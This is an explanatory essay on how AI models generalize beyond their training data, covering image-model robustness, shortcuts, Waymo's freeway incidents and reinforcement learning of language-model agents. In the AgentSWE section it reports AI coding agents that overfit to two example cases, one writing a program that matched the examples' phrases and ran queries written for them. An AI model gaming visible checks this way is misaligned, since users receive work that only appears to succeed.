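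The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, where every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment, and to less general agents. The proof also requires competence at every goal, which seems stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

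This theorem covers new goals in the home environment but not new environments, since the probabilities never change. Coping with new environments takes more knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes nearly the best decision under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a *causal* model, which describes what influences what. With the right probabilities, an agent could in principle plan perfectly at home without knowing what would happen if someone interfered with one part of the environment.

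Their proof also uses the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. An experimenter tells it that cloud seeding will guarantee rain on a fraction *q* of days, chosen at random, and won't affect the other days. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when *q* reaches 0.375, it must treat the natural chance of rain as 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Repeating this for every variable that affects the outcome, alone and in combination, reveals the whole causal model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly less accurate.

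The theorem applies to almost all environments of the kind it describes, but its assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with shifts in every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the environment, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. The proof also assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This last assumption strengthens the result in one respect, because an agent that is not told needs at least as much knowledge to cope.

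Richens and Everitt prove the converse too. An agent with an accurate causal model can find nearly the best decision under any such shift, if it knows what has changed. Nothing in the mathematics prevents a highly optimized agent from having such a model. Knowledge of how floods start doesn't have to be divided between environments the way a supply of sandbags does. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will produce an accurate causal model, and sometimes the training data make it impossible to learn one.

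Suppose the medical records from one hospital ward show that a disease and a rash tend to occur together. The disease might cause the rash, or the rash might let in the infection that causes the disease. Both explanations can fit the records equally well, and an agent that only diagnoses patients on that ward doesn't need to know which is right. On another ward, every patient has received a cream that removes the rash. The cream makes the disease rarer if the rash causes it, but if the disease causes the rash, clear skin is no longer evidence that a patient is healthy. Without further assumptions, the agent can't learn which explanation is right, however many of the first ward's records it trains on, but it could learn this from diagnoses on the second ward.

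## Do AI models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data?

The theorems leave open how often training on real data produces models that work on other data. To test this, researchers can train many models on the same kind of data, then measure each model's accuracy on new examples of that kind and on examples from a shifted distribution. They can plot each model as a point on a graph, with accuracy on familiar data on one axis and accuracy on shifted data on the other. If optimizing for familiar data generally made models worse elsewhere, the points would slope downward.

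### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for more than 3,000 models, ranging from neural networks to much older methods. Many of the models learned to recognize ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, in small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar photographs came from attempts to rebuild the collection with new pictures, from other collections with the same labels, or from adding artificial fog. Other models were tested on identifying land use in satellite images from later years, or animals photographed by automatic cameras in new places.

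In most of these tests, the points lay very close to a rising line. Home accuracy accounted for more than 99% of the variation in away accuracy on the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and for 98% on the satellite images. The fit was looser on the wildlife photographs, at 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for the others. Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more examples moved it along the line but rarely off it. Optimizing a model further for home therefore usually improved its performance away from home as well.

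The models still did worse on the shifted data. A line can preserve the ranking of models even when all of them are much less accurate away than at home. A simple theory from the same paper illustrates this. It measures accuracy in standard deviations on a bell curve, where 50% is 0, 84% is 1 and 97.7% is 2. For some simple kinds of shift, a model's away score on this scale is roughly its home score multiplied by a constant. The table shows what happens if the constant is 0.7.

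| Home accuracy | Away accuracy | Drop in points | Errors away ÷ errors at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The model that is most accurate on familiar data is also the most accurate on unfamiliar data, although it makes five times as many errors on the unfamiliar data. The gap between the two accuracies, in percentage points, grows and then shrinks as accuracy on familiar data rises.

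The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, which would not hold if an opponent chose the shift. It also assumes that the shift preserves the overall pattern of variation in the images. Miller and colleagues tested this second assumption by adding two kinds of random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Home accuracy accounted for 93% of the variation in away accuracy when the noise varied in the same way as the photographs, but only 44% when the noise affected every pixel independently.

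The line did not hold at all on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. The unfamiliar images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar images ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new hospital.

### Models that are equal at home

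A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but differ in other ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an epidemic forecast. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the number of people each one infects per day minus the share of infected people who recover per day. Suppose one model assumes that each infected person infects 0.3 people per day for ten days, and another assumes 0.7 per day for two days. The growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the first and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in the second, so both fit the early data equally well. But the first implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%.

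D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. They also made 30 versions of a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table shows each group's average accuracy ± standard deviation.

| Test images | Standard network | Larger network |
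|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The larger network is more accurate on familiar data and much more accurate on the altered photographs, as the line would suggest. But within each group, accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of accuracy on the altered photographs. Two copies of the standard network with the same score on familiar data could easily differ by three or four points on pixelated images. Accuracy on familiar data can therefore distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two good ones.

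The same thing happened with medical models. The performance of ten versions of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera they weren't trained on than on the standard test. In another test, 1,000 ways of predicting eye pressure from genes did about equally well on British patients, but the small differences between them barely predicted how well they did on other patients.

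Underspecification makes brittleness partly a matter of luck. Some of the cancer detectors kept nearly all their accuracy at the new hospital, so strong performance at home did not always lead to a large drop elsewhere. But the developers could not have identified those models from their home scores.

### Shortcuts that work only at home

Sometimes a model does better on familiar data by relying on a feature that will mislead it on unfamiliar data. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut*. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information that was not in the image, so ignoring it could lower the system's score on familiar data. But a patient who hasn't yet seen a doctor has no ink marks.

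Models may also use shortcuts they don't need. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that standard training can make a model rely on an image's background even in easy tasks that it could solve from the object alone. Such a model could in principle drop the shortcut without losing accuracy on familiar data. But when the best accuracy on familiar data requires the shortcut, as it may have with the ink, there is a trade-off with accuracy on unfamiliar data.

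Such trade-offs occur in practice. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same cancer images to study ten networks that differed only in their random starting points. They retrained the last layer of each network many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on images from the new hospital, although their scores on familiar data differed only slightly. The researchers then trained thousands more versions with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Among these, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data first rose together, but past some point accuracy on unfamiliar data fell as accuracy on familiar data kept rising.

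Earlier researchers had missed this pattern partly because of which models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar scores on familiar data and very different scores on unfamiliar data. They found inverse relationships of varying strength in four of five other datasets, including one in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. In these cases, models did worse on unfamiliar data than they had earlier in training, but not necessarily worse than an untrained model.

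*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a related trade-off in two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training them on more kinds of pictures in which a shortcut fails made them better at other pictures where shortcuts fail, including kinds they had not trained on, but worse at ordinary pictures. Their high scores on ordinary pictures may have depended partly on shortcuts.

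Avoiding shortcuts is difficult if developers don't know what the new conditions will be. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed for unfamiliar data on seven collections of images. Ordinary training, done carefully, did at least as well. Teney and colleagues object that studies that select models by their scores on familiar data can discard the models that do best on unfamiliar data.

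Selecting models with only a few examples from the new conditions can make them look more robust than they are. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), most datasets had only two examples of each rare group that did not fit the shortcut. A model that guesses between two answers gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so a search through many models will easily find one that looks robust by chance. The selected models scored much lower on the final test than they had during selection.

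### Unfamiliar data or a larger home?

Recent work still finds that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image models as conditions gradually change, reports that larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, and that their higher accuracy on familiar data fully explained this advantage. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link as so well established in language models that it controls for performance on familiar data before comparing results on different unfamiliar tests.

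Recent models train on much of the internet, so it has become harder to tell which data are unfamiliar to them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on hundreds of millions of images with captions. It did unusually well on drawings and paintings, which models trained on photographs had handled poorly. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests whether CLIP did well because the test images were already in its training data. Removing the training images most similar to the test images made little difference to its performance.

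That still left millions of other drawings in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed nearly all of them and trained a new version of CLIP on 57 million photographs. They compared it with versions trained on equally large sets that included drawings, paintings and other artwork.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
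|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample, perhaps a tenth artwork | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs with 13 million artworks | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model lost more than half its accuracy on artwork when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. Most of CLIP's apparent robustness to artwork came from having artwork in its training data. Training on photographs still helped somewhat. The model identified far more artworks than it could have by guessing, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer artworks to reach a given accuracy.

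The mixed training also barely reduced performance on photographs. Developers can therefore prevent some brittleness by broadening the home environment, if they can anticipate the new conditions and collect examples of them.

A complete list of a language model's training text would not be enough to tell what is familiar to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the conditions a language model meets include the user's goals, the form of the conversation and how someone judges the answers. So a task can be new to a model even if it includes a familiar question.

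A high score on unfamiliar data may also be an accident. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables of data, and shows that they give the same answer every time when the input is far enough from the training data. Their accuracy then depends on how common that answer is. For example, a model that always predicts a low income will look more accurate on a group with few high earners, even though it no longer uses any information about the individuals.

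### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The strongest models now make so few errors on many tests that their consistency has become more informative than their error rate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times.

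The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. All five got at least one of the 16 answers right in every family. The gap between how often a model got at least one answer right and how often it got all 16 right was 8 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 80 for the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

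A low floor arises partly because small error rates compound over many questions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors occurring at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Among the top 12 models, most question families with any failures had them on only one version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. The lack of a general skill does not easily explain such failures.

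The gap is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions. When a model answers the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, a distribution shift cannot explain the difference, because the conditions have not changed. The variants change the conditions slightly, but they were about as hard as the originals, and nobody established which versions were closer to the models' training data. The test therefore measures neither a home drop nor a net loss, but it does show that one correct answer is poor evidence that a model will handle a slightly different case.

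Some of the errors do seem to come from relying on familiar material. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what had changed. Mistakes in visual perception were far more common, at 73%, but these may come from weak vision rather than unfamiliar images. *OODBench* (2026) suggests that difficulty and unfamiliarity are different problems for models that interpret images, because the models showed different patterns of failure on unfamiliar images than on hard but familiar ones.

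Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions because at least one earlier model had failed them, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. The gap also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked the human testers to answer the variants or repeat their answers. The testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, even after the researchers removed questions that more than one in four testers missed.

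### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide a test outside the laboratory. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, found that over more than 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

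On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of freeway closed for construction near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

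Both can be true because the crash rates are averages over conditions that Waymo largely chose. Its cars operate in 13 areas, and Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five. If a rare condition made up 0.1% of all miles and had ten times the usual crash rate, it would raise the overall rate by less than 1%. A car could therefore be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous at a closed lane. The incidents don't show that it is worse than a human there, since people also drive into construction zones and Sataua gives no comparable rate for human drivers.

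The closures were not entirely new to Waymo, which had paused freeway rides and made changes after similar incidents in May. Its cars continued to enter construction zones after service resumed, so knowing about this type of situation had not been enough for Waymo to make them handle every instance of it.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles in its crash record. Remote staff can also help when a car gets into difficulty, so the crash rate measures the cars and their human support together. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, whatever their average crash rate.

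## Does reinforcement learning narrow an agent or broaden it?

An image classifier learns from pictures that somebody else collected. In reinforcement learning, an agent generates its own training data by acting, so what it learns depends on what it already tends to do. For a language model, the training usually goes like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as buying a particular lamp from a simulated online shop.
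2. It attempts the task several times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program scores each attempt, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, which gives the attempt's *advantage*.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and actions from the others less likely. Then it moves on to new tasks.

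If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose only one approach works, and the model tries it once in 10,000 attempts. It would then take about 1,250 groups of eight, on average, to produce one success.

An agent's actions also determine what it sees next. A robot that always turns left never learns what is on the right. As training makes an agent's behaviour more consistent, the agent may see less and less of the world. But if success at home requires a skill that is useful elsewhere, the same training can broaden the agent. The gap between its scores at home and elsewhere nearly always grows, because training raises the home score most. It is less predictable whether the score elsewhere also falls below its level before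 training.

### From memorized levels to generated worlds

For years, researchers mostly tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained on, so an agent could score well by memorizing a series of moves. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game with levels generated by a program. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new ones, and some gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

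The 2020 Procgen benchmark is a set of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program. In some of the games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on unseen levels as on the training ones. In many, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels. This was a fairly mild test of generalization, though, because the unseen levels came from the same generator and had the same rules and controls.

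DeepMind went much further in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates new games as well as new landscapes. The final agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They earned at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never played. A memorized routine could not have achieved this, although earning some reward is a weak test, and the agents' bodies and the physics stayed the same throughout.

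### Harder tasks and new environments

Language-model agents start with far more knowledge than these game players, so they might need less variety. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using five text environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

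Within an environment, models trained on easy tasks also improved on harder ones. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, nearly as high as training on the hard tasks themselves (81.4). Scores on hard search questions rose much less, from 10.4 to 21.1. These results are better than those of the mathematics study described earlier, in which models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. One possible reason is that easy and hard shopping tasks use the same buttons and pages.

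New environments were another matter. The table shows how many points the larger model gained or lost, with home gains in bold.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
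| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points at home and 3.4 elsewhere, and the smaller model gained 51 and 3.3. Training in one environment therefore usually widened the gap between home and other environments without causing a net loss elsewhere, although scores fell in 12 of the 40 comparisons across both models.

Some of the transfer has a clear explanation. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the shop's search bar. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for key details, which also works in a shop. Xi and colleagues also explain the worst loss, from BabyAI to WebShop, by saying that the model came to depend on the list of available actions BabyAI provides at every step. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to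 28.4.

A second study, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), found losses almost everywhere. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory) and tested it in the others. Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they first prepared two starting models. One had brief reinforcement learning on WebShop. The other had supervised training on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

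Further reinforcement learning in one environment lowered scores elsewhere in 16 of 18 comparisons. For example, training on ALFWorld reduced Llama's success rate on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%, whereas it had raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score. Part of the difference may be that Llama had only just learned the WebShop task. The original Llama scored near zero, so 15.2% is a loss only relative to the prepared model. That can't explain why further training on WebShop cut Llama's success rate on ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%. The two studies also used different models, and Xi and colleagues gave partial credit in WebShop while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes.

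### Which environments do the least harm

Liu and colleagues compared the four environments by how much text the agent had to read at each step and how many steps an attempt took, counting every failure as 50 steps. The table covers the model with supervised preparation. The last column averages the model's changes in the other three environments.

| Trained on | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Gain at home | Average change elsewhere |
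|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which require both long plans and a lot of reading, reduced performance elsewhere the least. Realism seems to have mattered less, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a household. But ALFWorld also produced the largest gain in the training environment, so the model may have lost more elsewhere because it had changed more. To check this, the researchers trained the model on Sokoban for twice as long. Its gain on Sokoban rose to 68 points and its average loss elsewhere rose to 4.7, still less than after ALFWorld. More training therefore did more harm, but the environment also mattered. Four environments are too few to establish which of their features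 was responsible.

Adding irrelevant text is a more direct test, because it changes how much the agent must read without changing the task. In half of the training attempts, the researchers inserted irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall. Scores in other environments improved in 11 of 15 comparisons. After training on WebShop with these distractions, the second model succeeded on ALFWorld 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% after training without them and 21.9% before reinforcement learning. Of the 15 scores, only this one exceeded the starting model's, so distractions reduced the net loss but rarely removed it.

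Letting the model reason in words before acting made a larger difference in some cases. After training on ALFWorld, the second model succeeded on WebShop 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Reasoning sometimes reduced gains in the training environment. When trained on Sokoban, the same model gained 61 points there without reasoning and 36 with it, but the version without reasoning did worse in all three other environments. This fits the idea that a model can learn a quick routine that works only in its training environment. However, the models trained without reasoning also had to act without it during the tests, which might have lowered their scores even before training.

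### New abilities or sharper old ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a model something new, or it might only make the model more likely to use an ability it already had. Researchers call the second *sharpening*. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2025 study by Yang Yue and others that supports sharpening. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had only a few tries at a problem, but the base models caught up when both had many.

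Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score while removing an ability that the model rarely used but might need in a new environment. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, so it averages 26% on a single try. Training raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to zero, for an average of 47.5%. Given 200 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

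Sharpening can occur even without useful feedback. When Clay and colleagues trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, its scores on mathematics tests rose. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the training probably made already likely answers more likely. OLMo 3 was less likely to give the right answers to begin with, and its score on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32% after similar training.

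Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied when training goes beyond sharpening. They trained small language models from scratch on millions of puzzle games, in which a key might open a chest. In 95% of cases the key works four times in five. In the other 5% it never works, and the player needs a different tool, such as a hammer. After *k* failures, the probability that the key is useless is

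0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*),

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best policy is to try the key twice and then switch.

Reinforcement learning made the models more decisive when the original games often showed players switching. The probability of switching fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. But when players in the original games switched in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Training reduced the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half.

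The amount of useful experience limited learning. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of learning was about 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. These numbers apply to this puzzle, but the same count also predicted learning across different model sizes and training settings.

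When a model learned to switch to the alternative tool during training, it usually did so for all nine obstacles in the test. One model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. Rewarding a few successes had taught a general rule, but the obstacles it covered all worked the same way.

### How hard is it to go beyond the base model?

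Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a more general limit for simplified language models in which only the final layer learns. They call it the base model barrier. Suppose a model must make *N* choices in a row, each with *k* options, and only one sequence is correct. If it already produces that sequence with probability α, the number of answers that someone has to check before its error falls to ε grows roughly in proportion to 1/α + 1/ε. This number is manageable when α is 1%, but not when a model guesses at random on 20 choices with ten options each, because α is then 1/*k*^*N*, or one in 10²⁰.

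With rewards only for complete answers, reducing the average error well below the base model's can therefore take exponentially many checks in the worst case. Rewarding each correct step removes this problem because the model can find one choice at a time. The number of checks then grows with *N* × *k*, which is 200 in this example, instead of *k*^*N*. The barrier applies to a particular kind of feedback, not to reinforcement learning in general. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out cases like the puzzle, where success on some problems made success on others much more likely.

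Clay and colleagues tested step-by-step rewards on a single competition mathematics problem. A version of Qwen2.5 solved it 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with rewards only for the final answer, and 92.2% after training with rewards for five intermediate steps as well. Better feedback can therefore greatly strengthen a rare ability. The result is weaker evidence that feedback can create a new ability, since a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time would probably solve the problem within 50 tries. When the researchers first suppressed the right answer until the model never gave it, neither kind of reward brought it back, although the step-by-step rewards restored some of the intermediate reasoning. Designing the step-by-step rewards also required knowing the solution.

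### What the model forgets

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate supplied answers, including ones it would rarely have given on its own. Reinforcement learning mostly adjusts the probabilities of the model's own answers, so it should disturb other abilities less. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Maggie Huan and others that found less disturbance on tasks with a single question and answer.

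For agents that take many steps, the evidence is less direct. Xi and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on one environment until it stopped improving, then on a second. When the model was trained on WebShop and then TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there. Other pairs gave broadly similar results. The experiment shows that the model forgot little, but not whether it forgot less than it would have with supervised fine-tuning, because the researchers did not run the same sequences with that method.

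Earlier supervised training can also make some abilities more robust to later training and others more fragile. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop success rate of Liu and colleagues' first model from 34.4% to 15.0%. The rate fell only from 38.3% to 34.0% for their second model, whose supervised training had included WebShop but not Sokoban. However, training on WebShop lowered the second model's Sokoban success rate from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the first model's stayed at about 12.5%.

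Reinforcement learning can cause severe forgetting if the rewards are bad enough. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards. When all the prompts were mathematical, this mainly damaged the model's mathematics, but with 10,000 varied prompts it damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

### Ninety on the examples, ten on the test

A program can fail outside the examples used to build it even when no model has changed. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. In one group of tasks, the builder started with an empty folder and two example cases, and could revise its work after feedback on them. The finished agent was then tested on six unseen cases, which also covered requirements missing from the examples. Eleven of the 50 finished agents scored at least 90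 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

Both overfitting and failed execution contributed. Across all 50 agents, 157 of the 270 recorded attempts at unseen cases failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. But overfitting caused some of the failed executions. One builder wrote a 2,073-line program for analysing databases that recognized phrases from its two examples and ran queries written for them. It scored 96 on the examples, but on five of the six unseen cases it stopped within a hundredth of a second because it did not recognize the request.

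A second group of tasks, in which builders improved agents that already worked, provides clearer evidence of overfitting. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on unseen cases, even though both came from the same pool. One builder raised its agent's score by 59.4 points on the examples and lowered it by 15.1 on the unseen cases. More examples did not reliably help. In a separate test on building slide-making agents, the average score on unseen cases rose from 4.2 with no examples to 33.5 with two, then fell to 15.2 with four, though each figure averages only three attempts.

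These results show that optimizing against very few cases can produce extreme brittleness, even when the optimizer is a capable AI that has the full requirements. They don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because the builders edited software and didn't change any model's parameters.

### When reward training narrows and when it broadens

Reinforcement learning is most likely to narrow an agent when the agent can earn the reward with a routine that works only in its home environment. Such a routine is more likely to be enough when training covers few distinct situations, or when the environment supplies help that will be missing elsewhere, as BabyAI does with its list of actions. Narrowing is also likely when the behaviour needed elsewhere rarely succeeds in training, because rewarding the agent's usual behaviour then makes the needed behaviour even rarer.

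Reinforcement learning is more likely to broaden an agent when the tasks are too varied for one routine and require skills that are useful in other environments, such as searching well. It also helps if the agent succeeds often during training and is rewarded for intermediate steps when the final answer is hard to reach. The Qwen, Llama and OLMo models also had broad pretraining, which gave reinforcement learning many abilities to build on.

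Adding training environments helps only if they teach something useful. Xi and colleagues found that training on all five environments, either mixed together or one after another, gave good results in all of them. But when a model trained on TextCraft was trained further on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. Order could also matter. Models trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than models trained in the reverse order. These scores measure only success at the intended task, so they can't show whether a failing agent lost an ability or used it for a different aim.

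## Must a generalist be worse than a specialist at each task?

A model trained in many environments to do shopping, household chores and mathematics might be worse at each task than a model built for that task alone. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that, because of this tradeoff, the field should stop pursuing artificial general intelligence. Their slogan is that the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not be the one that folds the laundry. They want researchers instead to build systems that can quickly learn any useful task, including tasks people can't do, and to measure progress by how fast a system learns.

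### The case for specialization

The argument begins with people, who seem general but evolved to be good at what survival required. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, and he looks good at chess because other people are bad at it. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, has called human generality "simply an illusion", quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

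The next steps in the argument give reasons why specialists should win. In nature, adapting to one niche often reduces performance in others, and markets eliminate firms that do nothing well enough. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that a learner can outperform others only if it suits its problem. Resources are also finite, so a system that divides its energy evenly among infinitely many tasks has none for any single task. Tasks that a model learns together can also interfere with one another, which the paper calls *negative transfer*.

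Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. On their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so even if brains have this ability in principle, their limited memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

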